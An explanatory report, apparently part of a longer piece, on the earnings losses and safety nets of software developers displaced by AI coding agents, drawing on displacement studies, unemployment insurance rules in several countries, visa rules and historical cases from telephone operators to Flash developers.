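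Displaced workers also had less stable jobs for up to ten years. Among men who lost long-held jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, death rates rose by as much as 100% in the years just after the layoff. Davis and von Wachter consider this a very bad case because the local recession was so deep, but they also cite studies that found higher death rates after job loss in Sweden and Norway.

### A worked loss

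An invented example shows what such percentages mean for a developer. She earns $130,000 when her employer cuts her job. In the first year she loses 40% of her pay, roughly what five months without work would cost. She then takes a job that pays less than her old one would have, and the gap narrows from 20% to 10%:

| Year | Share of old pay lost | Loss | Loss discounted at 5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
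| 1 | 40% | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| 2 | 20% | $26,000 | $24,762 |
| 3 | 15% | $19,500 | $17,687 |
| 4 | 10% | $13,000 | $11,230 |
| 5 | 10% | $13,000 | $10,695 |
| Total | 95% | $123,500 | $116,374 |

Her five-year loss is 0.95 of a year's pay, or 0.90 after discounting. If the pay gap closes in year six, she loses nothing more. If it stays at 10% through year twenty, she loses another $195,000, worth about $111,000 after discounting, which raises her discounted total to 1.75 years of pay. After discounting, these later losses are almost as large as those of the first five years, which include her months without a job.

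If she instead found an equally good job after five months, she would lose $52,000 in total. The cost of a layoff therefore depends more on the pay in the next job than on how long the search takes. The example leaves out tax, severance pay, unemployment benefits and company shares that she had not yet earned the right to keep.

### Why the next job pays less

Some of what displaced workers know is useful only to their old employer, but this can explain only part of their lost pay. A developer who has spent six years on a payments system knows which parts break and whom to ask, and most of that is useless elsewhere. If displaced workers were quickly learning a new employer's ways, their pay should have grown faster in their new jobs than it would have in the old ones. Jacobson and colleagues found that it did not, and concluded that the workers had lost some valuable feature of the old job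 that the data could not identify.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in pay after a job loss to changes in the skills that employers want. The skills required for new jobs in an occupation may change while a worker is employed in it. Workers who then lose their jobs and lack the new skills have to move to lower-paid occupations where their old skills still count.

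Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements to measure how much demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They then matched this growth to the pay of displaced workers before and after they lost their jobs. Workers from the occupations where demand for these skills grew fastest lost the most pay, mainly because many of them changed occupation.

It's unclear where developers would fall on this scale, because their jobs have always required software skills, and a count of such requirements may miss a change from writing code to directing agents. The mechanism still seems likely to apply to them. A developer whose employer never adopted agents, and who loses that job in 2027, may find that most advertised jobs require two years' experience with them. She could probably learn the tools faster than a typist could learn to program, which should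 make her loss smaller than the 45% suggests. If agents reduce the number of jobs rather than change the skills required, learning to use them will help her compete for the remaining jobs but won't increase their number.

Technology can also hurt experienced workers in an occupation that is growing. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations' tasks, and linked the results to American workers' pay records. It found that inventions that do workers' tasks for them predicted falling pay and more job loss for all workers. Inventions that make workers more productive raised employment and total pay in the occupation, but still predicted losses for older or highly paid people already in it.

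This doesn't fit well with the payroll evidence so far, in which older developers have done well and beginners badly. But it suggests that senior developers can't count on growth in their profession to protect their jobs, because new recruits already fluent with the tools could take much of the extra work.

### Dutch firms that automated

The studies of mass layoffs describe companies in trouble, but an employer that buys AI tools may be thriving. Firms that invested in automation are a closer comparison. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, found that the average established worker at such a firm in the Netherlands lost a total of 9% of one year's pay over the five years after the investment.

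In a 2020 working paper, Bessen, Goos and colleagues used Dutch firms' reports of what they pay outside specialists for automation, which includes self-service checkouts, warehouse equipment and automated customer service. Firms tend to spend this money in bursts. The researchers looked for years in which a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on automation, and followed people who had already worked there for three years or more. They compared these workers with people at firms that had a similar burst at least five years later. This is fairer than a comparison with firms that never automate, which tend to grow more slowly.

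Workers left gradually. In the fifth year, 12.5% of those still at the automating firms left, against 8.8% in the comparison group. Over the five years, the average worker spent about 13 extra days without a job, which accounts for most of the lost income. Daily pay for those in work did not clearly fall, whereas it does after mass layoffs. Extra benefits, nearly all unemployment insurance, replaced only about 15% of the lost wages.

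The 9% is an average over everyone who was at the firm, including the large majority who stayed. If automation pushed out one extra worker in ten, and those workers bore the whole loss, each would have lost about 90% of a year's pay. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but it shows that the average can be small even when some workers' losses are about as large as the one in the worked example.

Two of the Dutch results offer developers limited reassurance. Workers hired less than three years before the investment lost nothing on average, although firms may have chosen them with the new systems in mind. Workers also didn't lose pay when firms invested heavily in computers, but those figures cover hardware and exclude software, so a coding agent bought from an outside supplier is closer to the automation category. The data also end in 2016, and Dutch employers found it costly to dismiss permanent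 staff, while American employers can do so faster.

### Displaced Americans in January 2026

The most recent American figures come from the Displaced Worker Survey, which adds questions to the monthly household survey every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people lost a job they had held for at least three years, about 750,000 more than in the previous survey period. In January 2026, 66% of them had a job, 18% were unemployed and 16% had stopped looking or left the labour force.

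Among long-tenured workers who had lost a full-time job, found another and reported their pay, 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier. About 27% earned at least a fifth less than before, and 23% earned at least a fifth more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish results on displaced workers for developers or for computer occupations as a group. The narrowest category that contains them, professional and related occupations, also covers nurses, teachers and lawyers. Among displaced workers from that category, the share who were unemployed rose from 9.4% in January 2024 (*Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status*, 2024) to 20.4% in January 2026.

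Results by industry point in different directions:

| Industry of the lost job | Displaced workers | Employed in January 2026 | Unemployed in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 108,000 | 77% | 8% |
| Professional and technical services | 389,000 | 59% | 31% |
| All industries | 3,324,000 | 66% | 18% |

Both of those industries include software companies, but professional and technical services also include law and accounting firms. Each person in the sample represents roughly 3,100 others, so the information row is based on about 35 people and the row below it on about 125. The 31% could easily be 8 points too high or too low. It still suggests that many office professionals laid off in those three years had trouble finding work.

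This survey is a much weaker measure of loss than the studies based on pay records. It has no comparison group, so a worker back on her 2023 salary counts as having lost nothing. Workers also had different amounts of time to find a new job, from three years for those laid off in January 2023 to a few weeks for those laid off in December 2025. The survey came just after the job market for technology workers had been at its weakest, so developers laid off later in 2026 may have found work more easily.

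### How much of this applies to developers

Most of these studies cover long-serving employees, but many developers change employers every few years. Of the 7.4 million Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025, 4.1 million had held their job for less than three years. According to Davis and von Wachter, people with three to five years in the job had slightly smaller losses than average, and even those with less than three years lost a noticeable amount.

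The size of the layoff may also matter. Block's cut of about 40% would count as a mass layoff under Davis and von Wachter's definition, but Atlassian's cut of 10% would not. People who lose jobs in small rounds may find work more easily, because fewer colleagues with the same skills are looking at the same time. They may also find it harder, if employers suspect that the company picked its weakest staff.

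Some evidence suggests that developers will lose less than factory workers did. In Pennsylvania, people displaced from finance and services were earning about $2,500 a year less than expected after five years, compared with $11,200 for people displaced from steel and other basic metals. Changing sector greatly hurt factory workers, but a developer can move from a software company to a bank and still be a developer. Davis and von Wachter also point out that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship, and they chose to study the kind that often does.

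A reasonable guess is that an experienced developer who lost a job in the mid-2026 market will lose between half a year's and a full year's pay in total. A recession could double that loss. A lasting fall in demand for developers could too, because all the estimates come from periods when most people who lost their jobs could eventually find work in an occupation that still needed them.

### Developers who are never hired

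Graduates who never got a developer job have probably lost most from AI so far, because companies have mainly cut junior hiring rather than existing staff. These graduates have no old salary to compare with a new one, so researchers instead compare people who finished their education in good and bad job markets.

Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, linked Canadian university records to tax data for men who graduated between 1976 and 1995. Those who graduated when the unemployment rate was 5 points higher started on about 9% less pay. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten. Graduates in bad years began at lower-paying employers and caught up by moving to better ones. Those with the best prospects moved quickly, while those with the weakest took much longer or never fully caught up.

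Schwandt and von Wachter (2019), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, found losses of similar length among Americans who entered the job market between 1976 and 2015. The losses were larger for people with less education and for non-white workers, and government support offset only part of them.

A loss that starts at 9% and shrinks by one point a year adds up to 45% of a year's starting pay. For a graduate who would have started on $90,000, that is about $40,000 before discounting, much less than the experienced developer lost in the worked example. But that figure is an average across graduates in every subject, most of whom found something close to the work they wanted. Someone who settles for a $60,000 job outside software loses $30,000 in the first year. If the gap stays the same, the total loss passes $120,000 in the fifth year, and it would be larger if developers' pay rose faster.

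Although software hiring has slumped, the wider economy is not in recession, so a computer science graduate has a better chance of finding some kind of job than a graduate of 1982 or 2009 had. But today's graduates may find it harder to catch up later. The Canadian graduates did so by changing employers once hiring recovered, whereas advertisements for software jobs have recovered mainly at senior level, and employers now ask for more experience. A graduate of 2024 who has spent two years in customer support will have to compete with newer graduates for the few junior posts and won't qualify for the senior ones.

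## Which developers have no safety net

How much a developer suffers from losing a job depends on their safety net: unemployment insurance, severance pay, savings, health cover and the right to stay in the country. The developer in the worked example lost $52,000 in her first year without a job. A colleague on the same salary with a year's expenses in the bank could lose the same amount with little hardship. A third, whose right to stay depends on having a job, might have to leave the country.

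### What unemployment insurance replaces

American employers pay a payroll tax that funds unemployment insurance, and each state sets its own benefits. States commonly replace about half of a worker's earlier wages, up to a weekly maximum. Most developers earn far more than they need to qualify for the maximum, so that is what they get. Excluding allowances for children, the maximum ranged from $235 a week in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington State in January 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).

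A salary of $130,000 is $2,500 a week. If a developer on that salary is out of work for 21 weeks, or about five months, she loses $52,500 in pay and can claim this much:

| State | Weekly maximum | Share of weekly pay | Most weeks payable | Benefits over 21 weeks | Share of lost pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | $275 | 11% | 12 | $3,300 | 6% |
| Mississippi | $235 | 9% | 26 | $4,935 | 9% |
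| California | $450 | 18% | 26 | $9,450 | 18% |
| Massachusetts | $1,105 | 44% | 30 | $23,205 | 44% |
| Washington | $1,152 | 46% | 26 | $24,192 | 46% |

The real totals are slightly lower in the many states that pay no unemployment benefits for the first week. California, which employs more developers than any other state, has not raised its maximum weekly benefit since 2005.

Florida and Washington calculate unemployment benefits with almost the same formula, designed to replace half of earlier pay. But Florida's maximum benefit applies to anyone who earned more than about $28,600 a year, while Washington's applies only above about $120,000. A developer who earned $80,000 would therefore get half her pay in Washington and 18% in Florida.

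### Severance, health cover and savings

No federal law requires American employers to pay severance. The main federal protection is the WARN Act, which requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff. A layoff generally counts as large if it cuts at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 people who make up a third or more of the staff there. A company that dismisses 30 developers from an office of 400 owes them no notice under this law.

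Large technology companies often pay much more severance than the law requires. When Block cut 40% of its workforce, it offered laid-off American staff 20 weeks' salary, another week for each year of service and six months of health cover. A developer who had worked there for six years on a salary of $130,000 would get $65,000, more than she would lose in five months without work. A start-up that has run out of money may pay nothing, so severance tends to go to people who already had the best-paid jobs.

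Most developers also get health insurance through their employer. Under a federal law, COBRA, someone who leaves a company with at least 20 staff can usually keep the same plan for up to 18 months, but has to pay the whole premium plus a 2% fee. The average family premium in employers' plans was about $27,000 in 2025, so keeping family coverage costs roughly $2,300 a month. A spouse's plan or an individual policy may be cheaper.

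Many developers are paid well enough to look after themselves, but pay varies widely. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, far above the median for all workers. One in ten earned less than $80,000, and one in ten earned more than $211,000. These figures leave out web developers, who earn less.

Savings probably vary even more than pay, because they also depend on how long someone has been earning. Someone who saves 10% of an $80,000 salary for two years has $16,000, while someone who saves 20% of a $211,000 salary for ten years has $422,000, before any investment returns. American savings surveys don't report developers separately. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey of household finances, 55% of all adults said they had set aside enough for three months' expenses, and the share was higher among graduates and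 people with high incomes. Even if it were 80% among developers, one in five would not have three months' expenses saved.

Suppose the developer on $130,000 has a family, spends $6,000 a month and pays another $2,300 a month for health cover. Five months without work would cost her about $41,500. If she gets no severance, she would need about $17,000 of savings in Washington and $38,000 in Florida to cover what unemployment benefits don't. A mid-career developer might well have that much. A second job loss within a year or two would be harder, because she would have spent her savings and might not have worked long enough to claim full benefits again.

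Savings in an employer's shares are poor protection against a layoff, because the shares can lose value just when the employer cuts jobs, as Atlassian's did. Laid-off staff usually also forfeit shares they have not yet earned the right to keep.

### Graduates without a work record

Unemployment insurance covers people who have lost a job and earned enough recent wages, usually counted over the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. Washington requires 680 hours of work in that period, or 17 full-time weeks. A student whose only job was a twelve-week, full-time summer internship has 480 hours and doesn't qualify. California requires as little as $1,300 in wages in the highest-paid quarter, so the same intern might qualify there. Wages from a job at the student's own university generally don't count in either state.

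American universities award more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computing a year. If about 500,000 recent computer science graduates were in the labour force in 2023, the 6.1% unemployment rate that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated for that year means roughly 30,000 of them were looking for work. Some had lost a job and could claim unemployment benefits, but most of those who had never had a job could not, and they had no salary to save from.

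Many new graduates without jobs fall back on their parents. Federal law lets young people stay on a parent's health plan until they turn 26, so a 22-year-old whose parent has a plan can get health cover more easily than a 35-year-old. But payments on federal student loans normally start six months after graduation. A graduate whose parents can't help may have to take the first job available, even if it pays badly.

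Foreign graduates also have a deadline for finding work. International students make up 71% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025). They can usually work for a year after graduating on their student visa, and for two more years if their degree is in science or technology. Brown Immigration Law's *Impact of Employment Termination on Nonimmigrant Status* explains that they may be unemployed for only 90 days in total during the first year, and 150 days over all three years. A graduate who hasn't found a first job after about three months would therefore have to leave or change status.

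### Contractors and freelancers

A freelancer who invoices clients has no employer paying unemployment insurance tax, so normally can't claim unemployment benefits. The WARN Act covers only employees, so a client can stop sending work without notice. During the pandemic, Congress paid benefits to freelancers through a temporary programme that ended in September 2021.

Contractors who work through a staffing agency are usually the agency's employees and can claim benefits. They still have less protection than the permanent staff they work with, because a company that ends its contract with an agency doesn't owe the agency's workers severance. A company may also cut contractors first to spare its own staff, without announcing a layoff.

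Freelance developers seem to be fairly rare in the United States, but nobody has a reliable count. If 5% of the 2.5 million American developers worked for themselves, that would be 125,000 people.

Studies of online freelancing disagree about how coders have fared. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for software, website and app development on a large global freelancing platform had fallen by about 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work, such as audio and video services. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) looked at the work freelancers won and found that translators lost work and income while web developers gained.

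Both studies could be right. Clients may have posted fewer small coding jobs because they could now do them with a chatbot, while established developers used chatbots to finish more of the jobs that remained. Beginners looking for a first client would then be worse off. The technology slump may also have contributed to the fall in posts, since it reduced demand for coding more than for video editing. Both studies cover only the first months of chatbots, well before coding agents were available.

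Freelancers' losses are also hard to see in official figures. A freelancer whose clients send half as much work still counts as employed.

### Sixty days to find a sponsor

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs, and the right to stay depends on the job. The National Foundation for American Policy estimates that about 700,000 people live in the United States in H-1B status. About two-thirds of H-1B workers are in computer-related occupations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* (2025). That is roughly 460,000 people, or about 7% of everyone in American technology occupations. In the 2023 fiscal year, 72% of approved petitions were for people born in India, according to the same report.

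Under a rule in force since January 2017, H-1B workers who lose their jobs can stay in the United States for up to 60 days, or until their approved stay ends, if that is sooner. They can't work during that time unless another employer files a petition for them, but they can usually start the new job as soon as it does. Officials can shorten the 60 days in individual cases, though the law firm Seyfarth reports that they rarely have. These workers may also be unable to get unemployment benefits, because states pay them only to people who are free to take a new job, and H-1B permission to work is tied to a particular employer.

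The 60 days normally start after the last day for which the employer pays wages. A developer who stays on the payroll for a two-month notice period has about four months to find a new sponsor, while one who gets the same money as a lump sum on the day of the layoff has about two.

After the technology layoffs of 2022, over 90% of laid-off immigrants found another job in the United States, according to Revelio Labs' *What Happens When a Foreign Worker Gets Laid Off?* (2023). On average they spent 10 fewer days between jobs than American-born colleagues. They were also more likely to move to another state and less likely to change the kind of work they did.

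This is encouraging but probably too optimistic. The comparison of search times includes only people who found a job in the United States, so it leaves out everyone who had to go home. The figures describe immigrants in general, some of whom may have had green cards and no deadline. Employers outside technology were also hiring heavily in 2022.

A developer with 60 days to find work may find it, but has little time to wait for a better offer. H-1B workers change employers fairly often. The National Foundation for American Policy counts 68,167 approved moves in the 2025 fiscal year, about one for every ten people in H-1B status, and argues that this undermines the description of them as "indentured servants". But most of those who moved probably had a new job before they left the old one, which a laid-off worker can't arrange.

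In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period for H-1B workers who lose their jobs. Under the proposal, workers would generally have to leave the country as soon as the job ended, unless they had another right to stay, according to Prokerala's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026). The department argues that the grace period separates a worker's legal status from the job that justified it, and that ending it would save officials work. The public could comment until 10 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026).

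The department concedes that some workers would lose income and some could face deportation proceedings, according to Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. Shen wrote the comment for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members employ these workers. He argues that the change would create work for officials instead of saving it. One petition is enough now, but under the change a laid-off worker would have to apply at once for visitor status, and officials could not decide a new employer's petition until they had approved that application.

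Visitor status is already harder to get. The immigration lawyer Rajiv Khanna told Business Today (2026) that laid-off H-1B workers who apply for it are receiving many more demands for evidence and warnings of refusal. He sees only his own firm's cases, but other lawyers reported the same. If the department abolishes the grace period, paid notice would be the only time these developers could count on to look for work, and the law doesn't require it for small layoffs.

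### Staff of Indian IT service firms

Indian IT service firms write and maintain software for companies around the world. The five largest employ more than a million people, many of whom aren't developers. The largest of them, Tata Consultancy Services, laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025. The five firms added 16,055 staff between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

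TCS's workforce shifted from experienced staff to beginners even as it grew. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* that it grew by 13,537 in those six months, to 598,056. About 24,000 new graduates joined, so among everyone else, departures must have exceeded hires by about 10,000. Most of those who left probably resigned for ordinary reasons, since TCS loses more than 13% of its staff a year.

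Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that firms in India are laying off more people than they replace among staff with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She says AI is reducing the routine work in these jobs, and that the people who lose them may not have the skills for the new jobs in AI and cybersecurity. In the United States, by contrast, beginners have lost out. Experience seems to protect people less when it is in routine work, and in India a new graduate costs much less to employ than someone with ten years' service.

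Working for a profitable company doesn't protect them either. HCLTech cut its workforce by a net 3,292 between April and June 2026 while its net income rose 20% from a year earlier, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026). The company also approved 35 billion rupees of spending on AI data centres.

Workers and unions say some of the departures at TCS were forced resignations. In the autumn of 2025, an employees' group, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate, said the company had pushed about 2,500 people in Pune to resign or leave suddenly. TCS rejected the claim as inaccurate. No public record shows how many people resigned under pressure, because companies count them with everyone else who resigned.

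Indian law compensates workers dismissed as surplus, but not those who resign. Under the Industrial Relations Code, which took effect in November 2025, a worker dismissed as surplus after at least a year's service is owed a month's notice or a month's pay instead, plus 15 days' pay for each year of service. An engineer with ten years' service who earns 100,000 rupees a month would get about 600,000 rupees, or six months' pay. If she signs a resignation letter, she is legally entitled to none of it, although some companies pay severance anyway.

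The code also excludes managers, and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month. Software engineers who do technical work can usually argue that it covers them, but a team leader with ten years' experience may have to go to court to prove it. The strongest protection, a requirement to get government permission before a large layoff, applies only to factories, mines and plantations, so IT firms don't need permission.

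India has no general unemployment insurance. A government scheme pays half of earlier wages for up to 90 days, but only to people in an insurance system that excludes most workers earning more than 21,000 rupees a month. Experienced developers generally earn several times that. Developers who lose their jobs can draw on their provident fund, a compulsory retirement account, and those with five years' service also get a lump sum when they leave. Spending either one leaves them with less money for old age.

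### Denmark

In Denmark, most of the American groups above could get some cover. Workers, including freelancers, can choose to join an unemployment insurance fund, and members who have earned enough can claim benefits for up to two years. Graduates who join within two weeks of finishing a course can claim at a lower rate for up to a year, even if they have never had a job. Health care doesn't depend on employment, because taxes pay for it.

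Salaried employees are also legally entitled to three months' notice after six months in the job, rising to six months' notice after about nine years. A developer therefore has time to look for work while on full pay, whatever the size of the layoff.

Denmark's unemployment benefits are less generous to developers than their reputation suggests. They replace up to 90% of earlier pay, but the ordinary maximum was about 21,000 kroner a month in 2025. A developer who had earned 55,000 kroner a month would get 38%, a smaller share than in Washington State. But Denmark covers more people, and for longer. Over a year without work, the Danish developer would still get 38% of her pay, while the developer on $130,000 in Washington would get 23%, because her benefits stop after 26 weeks. A developer on the same salary in Florida would get less than 3%.

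Even in Denmark, developers who never joined an unemployment insurance fund can claim only means-tested assistance, and their savings or a partner's income can disqualify them. Developers who earn well and expect to find work easily have the least reason to pay the contributions, so some of them would be uninsured if demand for developers fell suddenly.

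## How workers displaced by earlier technologies fared

Governments, including those of Washington State and Denmark, design unemployment insurance for people who will soon find similar work. Economists disagree about whether history suggests that displaced developers will. Optimists point out that employment recovered after earlier waves of automation. Pessimists reply that the recovery often came too late for the people who had lost their jobs. Both can be right, because the new jobs may go to a younger generation. For each episode, it therefore helps to separate people already in the job from those who would have entered it.

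### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began replacing them with dial telephones and mechanical switches. The change was slow nationally, with dial reaching 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross date the last conversion to 1978. But the change was abrupt in each city, where engineers cut the old wires in a few minutes after two or three years of preparation.

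Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used differences in when cities automated their telephone exchanges to measure the effects. They studied about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

Because women's surnames changed when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from her neighbourhood, both in cities that had switched and in cities that hadn't.

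Telephone operators whose city switched to dial service were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a fall of about a third. Many would have left anyway, since up to 40% of operators quit each year. Women over 25 lost the most. Roughly half of those who lost an operator's job they would otherwise have kept had no paid work at the next census. Among operators of all ages who were still working, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paid occupation because of the switch.

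Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women had been before, although the estimate is not quite precise enough to rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. Women in their early twenties more often became typists and secretaries, which paid about the same. Teenagers more often became waitresses, which paid less.

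Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. This happened less in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. Absorbing these workers therefore depended on other employers having work to offer, and it did little to help the operators over 25.

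### Hand-loom weavers

British hand-loom weavers had their best years after factories began mechanising spinning in the 1770s, because cheap yarn created more work for weavers. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that the number of cotton weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817 they earned nearly twice what they would have earned if their pay had kept its earlier ratio to a building labourer's. Many displaced spinners became weavers, and some economists of the time concluded that mechanisation would always be this painless.

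Power looms moved weaving into factories, and their share of British cotton cloth output rose from about 5% around 1815 to 95% around 1845. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that a hand-loom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Weekly pay in the cotton factories stayed near 120 pence from 1806 to 1820. According to a parliamentary committee of 1835, a weaver's weekly earnings could buy about 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

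Most weavers stayed in the trade despite this. There were still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s, and their numbers fell sharply only later in that decade and in the 1840s. Some disliked factory discipline, but they also had few other jobs open to them. Cotton factories employed about 126,000 people in 1820, only 11,000 of them in weaving, and mill owners preferred women for the power looms because they could pay them less. For a weaver who was 25 in 1806, the decline could have lasted the rest of his working life.

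Newcomers made things worse for themselves and for the weavers already in the trade. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers grew by nearly a third between 1806 and 1820 while pay more than halved. Power looms can't explain all of this early fall, because they still wove very little of the cloth. Allen dates the collapse in pay later, to the 1820s, when the looms were spreading fast. The episode is good evidence that a trade can stay crowded for decades after it stops paying well, but it is less clear how much of the damage machines did.

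### Typists and secretaries

The office jobs that would-be telephone operators took instead later declined too. Word processors and then personal computers let managers type their own letters. According to official counts, American employers had about 300,000 typists and word-processing staff in 2000 and fewer than 50,000 by the early 2020s.

That is a fall of about 9% a year, which ordinary resignations and retirements could produce if employers didn't replace the people who left. Employers probably did cut typist jobs partly this way, but the counts don't follow individuals, so they can't show how many typists chose to leave. Some typists also kept doing similar work under another job title. If most of the jobs disappeared because employers didn't replace people who left, most of the loss fell on an uncounted group, the people who would have become typists and had to look for other work.

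### The dot-com generation

Software developers have also been through earlier shocks. In the late 1990s, when investors poured money into internet companies, about a third of skilled young people entering work in France joined the information and communication technology sector. Hombert and Matray (2021), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, used French employer records to compare their pay over time with that of similar people who had started in other sectors. Those who started in technology earned 5% more at first but 6% less fifteen years later.

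Hombert and Matray think the gap arose because the recruits learned skills that soon went out of date. It was concentrated in scientific and technical occupations. They found that it did not come from job losses, lasting weakness in demand for technology, or the kind of person who had joined.

If the pay gap moved in a straight line from 5% ahead to 6% behind, the recruits were ahead until about the seventh year, and their total loss over fifteen years was less than a tenth of one year's pay. But a gap that stayed at 6% for another twenty years would cost them more than a year's pay. Developers who start work in 2026 and spend their first years learning the habits of one generation of coding agents could face the same problem, even if they never lose a job.

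### Programming moves abroad

After 2000, American companies sent more of their programming to contractors in India and elsewhere. The number of computer programmers in the United States fell from about 530,000 in 2000 to about 390,000 in 2005, according to official employer counts. Over the same years, the number of software engineers, who did more of the design, rose from roughly 640,000 to 780,000.

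The gain and the loss almost cancel out. Many programmers may have moved up into the growing occupation, and some may have changed only their job title. The dot-com crash of 2000 and 2001 also cut demand for programmers everywhere, so offshoring was not the only cause of the loss. These figures don't measure how much pay individual programmers lost or for how long.

Students turned away from computing during the slump, and the number of bachelor's degrees American universities awarded in the subject fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to about 38,000 in 2009. The smaller classes probably faced less competition when hiring picked up. Students who had chosen computing during the boom graduated into the slump, and people who chose it in 2021 are in a similar position.

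### Flash developers

Adobe Flash was a popular tool for building animations, games and other interactive web pages. Demand for Flash work collapsed after Steve Jobs announced in 2010 that Apple would no longer support it. Horton and Tambe (2025), in *The death of a technical skill*, studied what happened next on an online marketplace where clients hire freelance programmers by the hour.

Hours of Flash work fell steeply but hourly pay did not, because developers left as fast as the jobs did, so those who remained had as much work each as before. Horton and Tambe found in an earlier draft that newcomers avoided Flash, and that younger developers and those with other marketable skills left most quickly. Developers had taken Flash jobs partly for experience they could sell later, and Apple's announcement made that experience nearly worthless. This mattered less to older workers, who had fewer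 years left to use a new skill.

The decline of Flash is the most encouraging of these episodes, but also the mildest. Flash was one tool among many, and the websites that dropped it still needed programmers to rebuild them with something else. Developers may also have lost income even if their hourly rates held steady, because they could have earned nothing for weeks while learning a replacement.

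### Dutch automation and German robots

In the Netherlands, automation pushed out existing staff and cost the average established worker 9% of a year's pay. In Germany, by contrast, industrial robots made existing factory workers' jobs with their employers more stable. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used German administrative records and estimated each region's exposure to robots. They found that factory jobs disappeared but new service jobs fully made up for them, and that the loss of factory jobs fell mostly on young people just entering work.

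*German Robots*, a 2017 draft paper, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014. The jobs were lost because employers created fewer positions for newcomers. Existing workers kept their jobs but earned less. According to the draft, the wage losses fell mainly on medium-skilled machine operators, while highly skilled managers gained.

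Employment law may explain part of the difference. In slides from 2018, *Adjusting to Robots*, Dauth and colleagues mention the legal cost of dismissing people, along with retraining inside firms. But dismissing permanent staff was costly for Dutch employers too, so law can't be the whole explanation. German firms added robots over twenty years, which gave them time to retrain people and wait for others to retire. Dutch firms automated in bursts, often in shops and warehouses, where there may have been fewer other jobs to move people into.

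The studies also measure different things. A study of adopters alone can miss jobs lost at their rivals, a problem that Acemoglu et al. (2025) raise for robots and that also applies to AI tools. The German study covers whole regions, including the rivals, which makes its finding about existing workers harder to dismiss.

American software companies have so far behaved more like the German factories by hiring fewer beginners and keeping most of their experienced staff. But they face far weaker legal limits on dismissals, so they could legally follow the Dutch pattern later.

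### Young workers in two earlier slumps

Another way to use history is to ask how today's young workers compare with those of earlier downturns. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* does this with official American counts of jobs by industry and age. Its researchers took the industries most exposed to AI now and looked at the same industries around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when the technology didn't exist. These are the changes in employment in the 21 states with complete records:

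| | 2001 recession and after | 2008–09 recession and after | 2022 to late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' fall in exposed industries, after allowing for the other three groups | −15% | −18% | −16% |

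The last row is almost the same in all three periods. Young people in these industries lost about as much ground twice before without AI, so the size of the recent fall is not enough to show that AI caused it.

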